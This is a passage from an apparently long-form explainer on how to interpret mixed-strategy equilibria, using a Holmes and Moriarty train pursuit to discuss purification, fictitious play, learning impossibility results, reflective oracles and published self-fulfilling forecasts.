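Holmes's indifference is harder to deal with, since against Moriarty's equilibrium odds all his choices have the same expected loss, and he has no reason to draw from the hat. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* gives him a reason by assuming that each player fears, to some degree known only to himself, that his opponent has found out his mixed strategy. Suppose Holmes thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that Moriarty has learned his odds and will respond optimally. If Holmes always gets out at Canterbury, he loses 100 if Moriarty has found out and an average of 40 if not, which makes 40.6 overall. If he tosses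 a fair coin, he loses 40.1 on average. If he draws from a hat with four Dover slips in ten, he loses 40, so the hat is now strictly the best choice, and it would be however small his fear. The article extends the idea to two-person games in general, and shows that players with such fears can come close to almost any mixed equilibrium while nearly all of them strictly prefer the strategies they choose.

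The reply gives a reason for a careful player to choose at random. An analyst who assumes that a particular player actually does so needs some evidence of it.

### Shares of a population

In the last pages of the thesis he submitted at Princeton in May 1950, Nash proposed a "mass-action" interpretation of mixed strategies, in which no player randomizes. He omitted it from the version he published in a journal the next year, and it appears in none of his other publications, according to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a seminar held when he received the Nobel prize.

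As Giocoli explains it, Nash assumed that each position in the game has its own population of players, that each round matches one randomly picked player from each population, and that the share of a population using each pure strategy is stable. The players need not know the structure of the game or have any special reasoning ability. They only have to learn from experience how well each action does.

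Suppose large populations of fugitives and pursuers meet at random on the Dover line. If 45 percent of the fugitives go to Dover, pursuers average a payoff of 45 there and only 32.5 at Canterbury. Pursuers who notice this will switch to Dover, so the shares will change. The shares in both populations can stay constant only when each side averages the same payoff at both stations, which happens when 40 percent of fugitives and 60 percent of pursuers go to Dover. Nash argued more generally that if people use only the actions that experience has shown to be best, the stable shares form an equilibrium.

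Each of these travellers may always make the same choice. A fugitive who has always gone to Dover loses 40 on average, like everyone else, as long as his pursuer doesn't know him. Holmes lacks this protection because Moriarty knows he is on the train and may know his habits. The population reading therefore suits encounters between strangers better than it suits this pursuit.

An analyst can use the equilibrium here to predict how often each strategy is played, and can check the prediction by counting. Nash expected it to hold only approximately, since information about past rounds spreads imperfectly and average frequencies are seldom quite stable. The larger difficulty is that he assumes stability. His argument shows that if the frequencies settle, they settle at an equilibrium, but it doesn't show whether they settle.

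Rubinstein's objection to the population reading is similar. In an earlier version of the notes, Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) write that anyone who uses this reading has to specify the evolutionary forces that rule out other steady states. Evolutionary game theory, which the biologist John Maynard Smith pioneered, is one reply. It tests whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning that any small group of mutants who do something else will fare worse than the rest and die out. The notes apply this test to the concert game, now with a single population in which any two people may meet. The mixture in which people insist on their own favourite two-thirds of the time passes, because insisting has a lower payoff than giving way when too many people insist and a higher one when too many give way.

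Other mixtures are unstable. In rock, paper, scissors with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and a small prize for both players if they tie, the only equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time. If a few players always choose rock, they average a third of the prize against the rest, like everyone else. When they meet each other, they always tie and collect the full prize, while an ordinary player who meets one of them still averages only a third of it. The rock players therefore do better, and their numbers grow. An analyst who forecast equal thirds would be relying on a balance that a small disturbance can upset, even though the equilibrium is unique. The reply therefore resolves Rubinstein's worry for some games and confirms it for others.

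### Private reasons

In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi showed how the probabilities in a mixed strategy can apply to a single contest even if no player uses a lottery. He assumed that no player knows another's payoffs exactly. Small private variations in payoffs then lead players to make definite choices that look random from outside, with almost the same odds as the mixed equilibrium. Game theorists call this result purification.

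In the pursuit, suppose each man has a private bonus for going to Dover. Moriarty's might be positive because he has an errand there, or negative because he dislikes the sea air. Each bonus is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 10. Each man knows his own bonus but only the range of the other's, and neither chooses at random.

Let p again be the probability that Holmes goes to Dover and q the probability that Moriarty does, as seen by someone who does not know the bonuses.

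1. A Moriarty with bonus m expects 100p + m at Dover and 100 − 150p at Canterbury. He goes to Dover if m is greater than 100 − 250p.
2. A Holmes with bonus h expects 50 − 150q + h at Dover and 100q − 100 at Canterbury. He goes to Dover if h is greater than 250q − 150.
3. The chance that a bonus exceeds some cut-off c within the range is (10 − c)/20. Putting in the two cut-offs gives q = 12.5p − 4.5 and p = 8 − 12.5q.
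4. Solving these two equations gives q ≈ 0.607 and p ≈ 0.409.

Moriarty goes to Dover whenever his bonus is above about −2.1, which happens 60.7 percent of the time. Holmes goes there whenever his bonus is above about 1.8, which happens 40.9 percent of the time. Each man has a definite best choice unless his bonus falls exactly on the cut-off. For example, a Moriarty with a bonus of 4 expects a payoff of 44.9 at Dover and 38.7 at Canterbury, so he goes to Dover.

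Bonuses centred on zero produce 60 and 40 instead of 50 and 50 because the stakes in the pursuit are much larger than the bonuses. If Moriarty went to Dover half the time, Holmes would expect −25 there and −50 at Canterbury. No bonus in the range could outweigh that difference, so Holmes would always go to Dover, and Moriarty would follow him. The odds therefore have to stay close to the point where the two stations have equal expected payoffs. Holmes's probability of going to Dover has to lie between 36 and 44 percent, because outside those limits Moriarty would make the same choice whatever his bonus. Narrowing the range of the bonuses tightens these limits.

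| Range of each bonus | Moriarty goes to Dover | Holmes goes to Dover |
|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | 62.1% | 44.8% |
| −10 to 10 | 60.7% | 40.9% |
| −5 to 5 | 60.4% | 40.4% |
| −1 to 1 | 60.1% | 40.1% |

As the bonus shrinks to nothing, the odds tend to 60 and 40. Harsanyi proved that mixed equilibria in almost all games are limits of this kind, as long as the private variations are independent of each other. This makes indifference much less of a problem, because the players produce the right odds without trying to, each acting on small reasons of his own.

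Rubinstein is not satisfied with this reading either, and he raises three complaints in the notes. One is that people give reasons for their choices, so it is hard to believe that a deliberate choice depends on factors the player himself considers irrelevant. This complaint applies to a version in which Holmes gets out at Canterbury because he had eggs for breakfast, but not to the version above, in which the bonus is a reason, though a small one, for the man who has it.

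The second complaint is that the predicted behaviour is fragile, since a change in something outside the model can change how often a player takes each action. Suppose Moriarty's errands become more pressing, so that his bonus now lies between 0 and 20, and Holmes hasn't heard. Moriarty's cut-off is still −2.1, so he now goes to Dover every time. A shift of 10 in his bonus, in a game with stakes of 100 and more, has raised how often he goes there from 61 to 100 percent. Once Holmes finds out and both men adjust, Moriarty is back at 61 percent, and Holmes has dropped to 37. The equilibrium odds are therefore a reasonable forecast when the players have up-to-date knowledge of each other's circumstances, but possibly a very bad one just after those circumstances change.

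Finally, an analyst who reads a mixed equilibrium this way should say what the private factors are, but those who use the concept rarely do. Harsanyi's theorem partly resolves this problem, because small variations of many different kinds all lead to the same odds in the limit. The analyst still needs a plausible candidate, such as a laboratory's knowledge of its own progress in some models of the AI race, and a reason to think that the rivals' private factors are independent.

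Independence matters because the analyst multiplies the two players' probabilities to get the chance of each outcome. In an example from the notes, two players each have a cautious and a bold action. If both are cautious, each gets 6. If only one is bold, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both are bold, each gets nothing. In the mixed equilibrium, each is bold a third of the time, so both are bold one time in nine, and each averages 4⅔. But suppose their private signals come from a common source that picks, with equal probability, whether only the first player, only the second, or neither should be bold, and tells each player only his own part. Each does best to follow his signal if the other does. Each is still bold a third of the time, but they are never both bold, and each averages 5. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Someone who knew only how often each player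 was bold, and multiplied those probabilities, would wrongly predict that both are bold one time in nine.

### Expectations about the other player

Robert Aumann in 1987, and Aumann and Adam Brandenburger in 1995, interpreted the probabilities in a player's mixed strategy as the other player's beliefs about what he will do, rather than as a description of his own conduct. On their account, Holmes chooses a station, and the 40 percent is Moriarty's uncertainty about which one, just as the 60 percent is Holmes's uncertainty about Moriarty's choice. These expectations are in equilibrium if every action that one man thinks possible for the other is a best response to what the other expects. Aumann and Brandenburger worked out what the players must know about each other for this to hold, and Giocoli notes that this includes common knowledge of their expectations.

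This view goes against von Neumann and Morgenstern, who refused to treat a rational opponent's choice as a chance event, but it makes sense of the concert game. The Bach lover needs no reason to go to Bach two times in three, because the two thirds is only how likely her friend thinks she is to go there.

If the probabilities describe only the players' expectations, the equilibrium predicts very little about what they will do. Given these expectations, either station is a best response for either man, so all four outcomes fit the equilibrium. A thousand separate pursuits in which every Holmes got out at Canterbury and every Moriarty went to Dover would fit it too. Neither man has to randomize, and the theory does not predict how often either will choose each station.

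Osborne and Rubinstein point out that the forecast may not even rule out actions that have zero probability in equilibrium. In the three-by-three game from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, the stable pair is row 2 and column 2, but a column player who expects row 2 loses 5 in either column 2 or column 3. His expectations give him no reason to avoid column 3, and if he chooses it, the row player, who was sure of column 2, is wrong.

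### One journey or a thousand

If Holmes draws lots, an analyst can forecast that he will go to Dover on about 40 percent of his next thousand journeys. The same forecast holds for a thousand strangers in his position if the shares choosing each station have settled. It also holds under Harsanyi's reading if Holmes's private reasons change from one journey to the next. If his private bonus for Dover were a lifelong taste, he would go to the same station every time until Moriarty noticed the pattern.

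Whether 40 percent is a good forecast for next Monday's journey alone depends on what it describes. If Holmes draws lots, it is the best forecast anyone could make before the draw. If he acts on private reasons, it is right for an analyst who can't see them, but someone close to him might be able to predict the station. If it is a population share, it applies to a single journey only when the analyst knows nothing about the traveller except that he is a fugitive, and Holmes is famous enough that an analyst would know more. If it is Moriarty's expectation, it doesn't support a forecast of either this journey or the thousand. An analyst who knows no more than Moriarty may adopt it as a personal guess, but the equilibrium doesn't guarantee that it will match what Holmes does.

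Nash seems to have thought in terms of repeated play even when writing about a game played once. The second interpretation in his thesis concerns what rational players would predict of each other, and there he says that a rational player would use the equilibrium mixture on average, as would turn out "if an experiment were carried out". A single play has no average, so he had to imagine the game being played many times.

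In his 1991 article, Rubinstein treats game theory as an inquiry into the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, and denies that it attempts to predict behaviour. Myerson holds that any prediction of how intelligent, rational players will behave has to be a Nash equilibrium, since otherwise at least one of them could do better by acting differently. Both can be right, because Myerson's argument rules out other predictions but doesn't show that the equilibrium probabilities are the chances of any actual event. To use them as a forecast, the analyst has to add the fact that the players choose using a random device, belong to a settled population, or act on private reasons the analyst can't observe.

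## Would rational players arrive at the mixture?

Holmes can find his 40 percent with a few lines of algebra, but he may see no reason to act on it because he is indifferent between the stations. This is the indifference objection to mixed-strategy equilibrium. If Holmes has no reason to use his odds, Moriarty has no reason to expect them, and therefore no reason to use his own.

### If Moriarty finds out

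The usual reply, as with the pursuit, is that even a slight fear of being found out makes the hat the better choice.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) summarizes another defense of mixing, from the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard. They require a choice to be self-ratifying, meaning that no alternative looks better once the player considers what his choice tells him about the world. Suppose Holmes believes that Moriarty predicts him accurately. Choosing Canterbury is then evidence that Moriarty will be there, so Holmes wishes he had chosen Dover. Choosing Dover fails in the same way. Drawing from the hat passes if Holmes then expects Moriarty to use his own 60 percent odds, because neither station looks better. The argument works only against a good predictor. If Holmes doesn't think his decision reveals anything about Moriarty, he is as indifferent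 as before.

The protection is weaker outside zero-sum games, as in the concert game. *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (Aumann and Maschler, 1972) gives an example with only one equilibrium. *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) gives a strategically equivalent game between two players, Alfa and Beta. Alfa's payoff is listed first.

| | Beta plays Left | Beta plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alfa plays Top** | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
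| **Alfa plays Bottom** | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, Alfa plays Top with probability 3/4 and Beta plays Left with probability 1/2. Alfa averages 3 and Beta averages 4. Alfa's odds make Beta indifferent between Left and Right, but they don't guarantee him an average of 3. If Beta always plays Right, she still averages 4, while his average falls to 2. He could instead play a maximin strategy, choosing the odds that make his worst-case average as high as possible. Here, unlike in the pursuit, the maximin odds differ from the equilibrium odds.

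| Player and odds | Average if the other plays the equilibrium odds | Lowest average the other can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alfa, equilibrium (Top 3/4) | 3 | 2 |
| Alfa, maximin (Top 1/2) | 3 | 3 |
| Beta, equilibrium (Left 1/2) | 4 | 3 |
| Beta, maximin (Left 1/4) | 4 | 4 |

By playing the maximin odds, each player can guarantee the equilibrium payoff on average, whatever the other does. Harsanyi recommended these odds in games of this kind in 1966. According to Ismail, Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend but thought the maximin odds seemed preferable. By 1985 Aumann was firmer, writing that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies" (quoted by Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*).

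A slight fear that Beta will learn his strategy can still push Alfa towards the equilibrium. If he plays Top 74 percent of the time and she learns this, Left is strictly better for her, and he averages 3.96 when she plays it. But he averages only 2.04 if she plays Right, so he is trusting her to act in her own interest, which Holmes never has to do with Moriarty.

However, the maximin odds are a poor forecast of how the players will act. If Beta expects Alfa to play Top half the time, she should always play Left, which gives her an average of 7. If Alfa expects Beta to play Left a quarter of the time, he should always play Bottom, which gives him an average of 4. If both act on these expectations, Alfa gets 1 and Beta gets 13. If Alfa foresees this, he will play Top instead, and the regress starts again.

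Ismail shows that a small change to the game undermines the case for caution. Each player gets a third action that always pays 0, and anyone who doesn't take it loses a tiny amount if the other player does. Only the third action is now sure to avoid a loss, so the maximin strategy pays 0 instead of 3 or 4. The original equilibrium is still an equilibrium, because neither player would give up 3 or 4 for 0.

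Hargreaves Heap and Seven nevertheless find games in which both players do better with cautious maximin strategies than in any Nash equilibrium. As long as one player has at least two actions and the other at least three, some of these games keep this property when all the payoffs change slightly.

One argument holds that competition will teach people to play equilibrium strategies even if reasoning doesn't. The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman similarly argued that firms which don't behave as if maximising profit will go out of business. But Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct games in which maximin players do better against each other than equilibrium players do against each other, and do no worse than equilibrium players when the two types meet. In a population of these two types, maximin players would spread at the expense of equilibrium players. The comparison leaves out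 players who adapt to whoever they meet, although Hargreaves Heap and Seven also give a game in which maximin players do no worse than opponents who choose the best response to maximin.

### What rationality rules out

Perhaps Holmes doesn't need a reason to mix, if reasoning about Moriarty's rationality at least tells him what to expect. Bernheim and Pearce independently worked out in 1984 how far such reasoning goes. An action is rationalizable if it survives the following test, which Schipper and Zhou set out formally:

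1. Strike out every action that is not a best response to any expectation the player could have about the other.
2. Strike out every action that is a best response only to expectations that include actions already struck out.
3. Repeat until nothing more can go.

The test assumes only that the players are rational, know that they are, know that they know it, and so on. Pearce showed that it gives the same result as repeatedly removing strictly dominated actions. An action is strictly dominated if some other action, or some mixture of actions, does better against everything the rival might do.

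In the zero-sum game with payoffs of 3 and 2 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row, the test leaves only row 1 and column 2. In the pursuit it removes nothing. Going to Dover is Holmes's best response if he thinks the chance that Moriarty will be there is below 60 percent, and stopping at Canterbury is best if he thinks it is higher. For Moriarty, Dover is best if he thinks the chance that Holmes will go there is above 40 percent, and Canterbury is best otherwise. Both stations survive the first step for both men, so the second step removes nothing either.

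All four outcomes are therefore compatible with perfect rationality, and so is any set of odds. Even a saddle point may not narrow the choices much. In the three-by-three game from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the test eliminates row 1, since row 3 has a higher payoff in every column. The other two rows and all three columns remain, although the only stable pair is row 2 and column 2.

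Reasoning from a definite starting guess, as in level-k models, gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on the guess and on the number of steps. Suppose each man starts by assuming that the other is equally likely to choose either station. If Holmes reasons one step from there, he goes to Dover. With two or three steps he stops at Canterbury, with four or five he goes to Dover, and so on.

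So the players need to know more than that they are both rational. Aumann and Brandenburger worked out in 1995 how much more. In a game between two players, their expectations form a Nash equilibrium if each knows

- the payoffs of both,
- that the other is rational, and
- what the other expects him to do.

For example, suppose Moriarty thinks Holmes is equally likely to choose either station, and Holmes knows this. Moriarty then expects a payoff of 50 at Dover and 25 at Canterbury, so Holmes knows Moriarty will go to Dover. Moriarty knows that Holmes expects this and, being rational, will stop at Canterbury. But then Moriarty can't think Holmes is equally likely to choose either station. Any expectations other than 40 and 60 percent lead to the same kind of contradiction.

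With two players, the result requires only one step of knowledge, rather than an endless chain of knowledge about knowledge. Common knowledge of expectations, which Giocoli lists, is needed only with three or more players. The result's weakness is its third condition, because Holmes is trying to find out what Moriarty expects, and Aumann and Brandenburger assume he already knows.

### Why Holmes cannot compute his best response

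If Holmes can't deduce what Moriarty expects, he might try to simulate Moriarty's reasoning. Koppl and Rosser (2002), in *All That I Have to Say Has Already Crossed Your Mind*, argued that Holmes's best response is not computable. A diagonal argument shows why, much like the one Alan Turing used to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

1. Suppose Holmes has a program that takes the text of any program Moriarty might be using, as long as that program eventually picks a station, and always names the station it won't pick.
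2. Moriarty can then write a program that takes its own text, runs Holmes's program on it, and picks whichever station Holmes's program names.
3. Holmes's program always gives an answer, so Moriarty's always picks a station. But it picks the one that Holmes's program ruled out.

So no such program can exist for Holmes. More computing power doesn't help, because Moriarty can have it too. If each man instead runs a full simulation of the other, Holmes simulates Moriarty simulating Holmes, and so on, and neither program ever finishes. The economist Ken Binmore described the same difficulty in 1987, in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, where he wrote that a machine can predict its opponent perfectly but not while also taking part in the game.

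This is a serious objection to defining rationality as choosing the best response to whatever the rival is doing, but it does not affect the minimax solution. Moriarty's program defeats Holmes if he names a station, but if he draws from the hat, he loses 40 on average against any program that has no access to the slip.

Linear programming can efficiently compute the equilibrium probabilities in a zero-sum game, even when the payoff table is large. Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out that for other two-player games, no known algorithm is guaranteed to find a mixed equilibrium in a manageable time as the game grows. Maximin strategies remain easy to compute in those games, and a player needs to know only his own payoffs to find them.

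### Learning from the record

Players who can't calculate an equilibrium might still learn it. In a procedure called fictitious play, each player treats the frequencies of the rival's past moves as the odds for the next one and chooses the best response. Neither has to know the other's payoffs or think about the other's reasoning.

Suppose Holmes and Moriarty repeat the pursuit many times. Both go to Dover the first time, and when a player's two options look equally good, he repeats his last choice. Their records then develop as follows.

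| Journeys so far | Holmes has gone to Dover | Moriarty has gone to Dover |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 40% |
| 100 | 39% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 42.4% | 60.7% |

The mathematician Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies approach equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, not only in the pursuit. An analyst who forecast long-run frequencies of 40 and 60 percent would be right.

On any particular journey, though, these players are easy to predict. Holmes gets out at Canterbury 118 times in a row, from the 782nd journey to the 899th, and then goes to Dover on the next 84. Just before the change, Moriarty gives Holmes a 38 percent chance of going to Dover, and he keeps treating Holmes as if he were mixing while Holmes repeats the same choice. If Moriarty looked at the order of the journeys as well as the totals, he would catch Holmes almost every time. Holmes's totals are close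 to the equilibrium, but his sequence of choices lacks the unpredictability that made the mixture safe.

In other games even the totals may never settle. Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) gives an example with three possible outcomes, A, B and C.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | A | C | B |
| **Row 2** | B | A | C |
| **Row 3** | C | B | A |

The row player prefers A to B and B to C, and the column player prefers B to A and A to C. In the only equilibrium, both use each of their options a third of the time.

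Suppose each player's favourite outcome is worth 2, the next 1, and C 0. Fictitious play starts at row 1 and column 1. The column player soon moves to column 3 to get B, the row player eventually moves to row 3 to get A, the column player then moves to column 2, and so on around the table. The phases last 1, 3, 9, 24, 63 and 162 rounds. Each is about 2.6 times as long as the one before, so by its end it makes up around three fifths of all rounds so far, and the frequencies keep swinging. In the pursuit the phases also grow, but only by a few journeys at a time, so each new phase changes the frequencies less.

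The players in Shapley's game also do better than they would in equilibrium. They never land on C, so each gets at least 1 in every round, and often 2. In equilibrium they would average 1.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that in some games perfectly rational players never learn to predict each other, whatever method they use, including ones more sophisticated than fictitious play. Their example is matching pennies, with treats instead of money. Each day, players A and B each show one side of a coin. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If they differ, A buys B either a coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

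Suppose that after ten days A notices that B has been alternating and expects tails next, so A plays tails. If B is also a good forecaster, she expects this and plays heads, and A's forecast is wrong. Both can forecast well only if at least one of them is about to randomize and the other knows the odds. A rational player randomizes only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. If, given the record, B expects A to play heads with a probability of 12.7 percent, for instance, her liking for cokes and chips must exactly balance her dislike of buying cones and shakes at that figure. After ten days there are only finitely many possible records, and so finitely many forecasts she could hold. Her tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the probability that they balance exactly at one of those forecasts is zero.

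This argument applies to players who care only about today. Foster and Young extended it to players with any degree of patience, in two-player zero-sum games where every equilibrium uses all the actions. They add a small random amount to each payoff once, before play starts, and tell each player only his own payoffs. With probability one, at least one player's forecasts never become accurate, even on average over time, and the players' strategies never settle close to an equilibrium.

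The result depends on the tastes staying fixed. If B's tastes changed slightly every day, as the private bonuses in Harsanyi's purification could, her definite choices would look random to A, and A could learn their odds. The result also depends on players acting on even the smallest difference in payoff. If B ignored differences of a hundredth of a cent, she could toss a coin. Foster and Young stress that the impossibility concerns the players themselves. An observer may still find that their average behaviour approaches the equilibrium, as it does under fictitious play.

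Foster and Young's result seems to conflict with one from 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that rational players do learn to predict each other if each initially gives some positive probability to the strategy the other is really using, a condition known as a "grain of truth". John Nachbar replied that this condition is much harder to satisfy than it sounds. Suppose each player in matching pennies believes that the other is tossing a coin with some fixed but unknown bias. Each updates this belief and chooses the side that looks better, which will sometimes be heads and sometimes tails. Neither is tossing a coin, so both have given zero probability to what the other is doing.

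To avoid this, the strategies that players consider possible have to include the best responses of players who hold such beliefs. Researchers took more than twenty years to find a large set of strategies with this property.

### Programs that share an oracle

The solution came from research on how to describe an artificial agent as part of the world it reasons about. Fallenstein and colleagues imagine two programs that play matching pennies and know each other's code. If both are deterministic, they can't both predict correctly, for the same reason that Holmes and Moriarty can't. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore give them an oracle, an imaginary device that provides answers the programs could not compute.

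A program can ask this oracle whether another program, which may use the same oracle, has more than a given probability of outputting 1. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is higher and no if it is lower. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues call an oracle that always meets these conditions reflective.

A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 more than half the time, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, it would be wrong because the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, it would be wrong because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. The conditions allow random answers at that probability, so there is no contradiction.

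Suppose Holmes and Moriarty in the pursuit are two such programs. Each asks the oracle a question whose answer is yes if Dover has the higher expected payoff for him and no if Canterbury does. He then goes to Dover if the answer is yes and to Canterbury if it is no.

1. Suppose the oracle always sends Moriarty to Dover. Canterbury is then better for Holmes, so the oracle must always send him there. But then Canterbury is better for Moriarty, and the oracle has given him the wrong answer.
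2. Always sending Moriarty to Canterbury fails in the same way.
3. The oracle must therefore answer Moriarty at random, which it may do only if his two stations are equally good. This requires it to send Holmes to Dover 40 percent of the time.
4. Answering Holmes at random requires his stations to be equally good as well, so the oracle sends Moriarty to Dover 60 percent of the time.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that this holds for any finite game. Programs of this kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on their questions, and they used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a reflective oracle always exists.

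This is probably the neatest answer to the indifference objection, because neither program chooses to randomize or needs a reason to. Each takes the better option, and the oracle randomizes because no definite answer would be true. The odds of 40 and 60 percent are the only ones with which the oracle can answer both questions correctly.

This result depends heavily on the oracle, though. Fallenstein and colleagues show that every equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that produces it, so in the concert game one oracle sends both friends to Bach and another sends both to Stravinsky. Sharing an oracle therefore determines which equilibrium the programs play, and two friends who can't reach each other have nothing that does this for them.

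*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem. Its set of strategies contains every strategy an ordinary program can compute, along with the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategy in the set their rivals are using. Players with such beliefs converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable game they repeat indefinitely. In matching pennies, if they care little about the future, they end up playing heads about half the time, even if none of them starts out intending to randomize.

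Foster and Young's argument fails here because Wyeth and colleagues don't allow payoffs to be shifted by arbitrary real numbers, and because their players' beliefs depend on the oracle. The oracle must return answers even in cases such as programs that never stop, and there is enough freedom in choosing those answers to give both sides of the coin exactly the same expected payoff. Players can therefore be indifferent, which had probability zero for Foster and Young's players.

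Wyeth and colleagues also drop the assumption that the players know the game. These players use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes players explore more, which matters because a player who always does what looks best may never try the action that would correct a mistaken belief. With Thompson sampling, the probability that each player's strategy is arbitrarily close to a best response approaches one.

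Suitable oracles are limit-computable: a program can approximate them ever more closely but can never determine how close it is, so nobody could use one to check a forecast by a deadline. The larger problem is that all the players must use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues themselves find hard to justify. They suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. They see no convincing reason for a player whose strategy is private to follow any equilibrium. They point out that someone who has seen an opponent usually choose rock might naturally choose paper.

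## What happens when the forecast is published?

Suppose an analyst publishes a forecast in the morning paper, and Holmes and Moriarty both read it before the train leaves. Each knows that the other has read it, and Moriarty acts on it.

| Published chance that Holmes goes to Dover | Moriarty expects at Dover | Moriarty expects at Canterbury | Moriarty goes to | Holmes therefore goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
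| 30% | 30 | 55 | Canterbury | Dover |
| 40% | 40 | 40 | either | either |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | Dover | Canterbury |

If the newspaper forecasts a 50 percent chance that Holmes will go to Dover, Moriarty goes to Dover, and Holmes, who can work this out from the same newspaper, gets out at Canterbury. If the forecast is 30 percent, Moriarty goes to Canterbury and Holmes goes to Dover. Only at 40 percent does Moriarty have no reason to prefer one station, and if the newspaper also gives Moriarty a 60 percent chance of going to Dover, Holmes has no preference either. This is the equilibrium forecast, and any other would give at least one of them a reason to act against it.

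Publishing a mixed-equilibrium forecast doesn't give either player a reason to fulfil it. Both are still indifferent among the strategies in their equilibrium mix, so the forecast's accuracy still depends on the players using a random device, being drawn from a settled population, or having private reasons for their choices.

### Filling the jump

Morgenstern thought in 1928 that publishing any economic forecast would make it fail. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts two replies from 1954, one by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. All three argued that a public prediction can still come true if people's reaction to it is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast causes only a small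 change in the outcome.

Simon wrote about elections. Suppose a candidate would win 60 percent of the vote without a published forecast, but loses a quarter of a point for every point the published forecast is above 50, because some of her supporters stay home. If a pollster publishes 60 percent, she gets 57.5. If he publishes 58 percent, she loses two points and gets 58, as forecast.

A forecast that comes true after it is published always exists when the reaction to it is continuous. On a square graph with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, the forecast comes true wherever the curve of outcomes meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A curve that runs from the left edge to the right edge without breaking or leaving the square must touch this diagonal somewhere.

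In the pursuit, Holmes always goes to Dover if the forecast is below 40 percent and never does if it is above. The curve therefore runs along the top of the square and then drops to the bottom, leaving a gap that the diagonal passes through. But at a forecast of exactly 40 percent, either man can use any odds without doing worse, so if we allow mixed strategies, every outcome from 0 to 100 percent is possible. This adds a vertical line to the drawing, and the diagonal crosses it at 40 percent.

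Nash used the same idea in 1950 to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. A forecast for the whole game is a list of odds, one set for each player, and each forecast has a set of best responses to it. A theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani then applies, because three conditions hold:

- The average of any two forecasts is also a possible forecast, and the set of forecasts includes its own edges.
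- Every forecast has at least one best response, and any mixture of two best responses is also a best response, since its expected payoff is an average of two equal amounts.
- Payoffs change gradually with the odds, so an action cannot become the best one without first tying with the old one.

By the theorem, at least one forecast is then a best response to itself. Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, quotes Nash's term for such a forecast, a "self-countering" set of strategies. If players cannot randomize, the second condition fails because there is no option between Dover and Canterbury.

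Outside a game, there may be nobody who can randomize at the threshold where the reaction to a forecast changes. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites the objection that real reactions are seldom continuous, so the 1954 result rarely applies. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A government imposes social distancing if the published chance of many infections is above one half, and distancing always keeps infections low. No published forecast can be correct, because a forecast above one half leads to few infections and a forecast of one half or lower leads to many.

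The proposed remedy is to publish two forecasts, one of many infections without distancing and one of few infections with it. Both are correct whatever the government does. This works well when the reader wants to know what will follow from his own decision. It doesn't help Moriarty, because a forecast conditional on both his and Holmes's choices is only the table of outcomes, which he already has.

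### When publication picks the outcome

In the concert game, the friends want to meet, so publishing a forecast has the opposite effect, for example when they can't reach each other but read the same newspaper.

| Published chance that the Bach lover goes to Bach | Her friend expects at Bach | Her friend expects at Stravinsky | Her friend goes to | She therefore goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.80 | Stravinsky | Stravinsky |
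| 66.7% | 0.67 | 0.67 | either | either |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.60 | Bach | Bach |

A forecast slightly above two thirds leads both of them to Bach, and one slightly below leads both to Stravinsky. Two thirds is an unstable mixed equilibrium, the tipping point between the two pure equilibria. It is a consistent forecast, as 40 percent is in the pursuit, but if the analyst published it with a small error, the players' response would make the error much larger. He would be right if he published "both will go to Bach", and also if he published "both will go to Stravinsky". By publishing, he settles which equilibrium the players will play, a question game theorists call equilibrium selection.

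The public signal doesn't have to contain any information. Economists in the 1980s studied "sunspot" equilibria, in which an event with no bearing on the economy determines the outcome because everyone expects everyone else to react to it.

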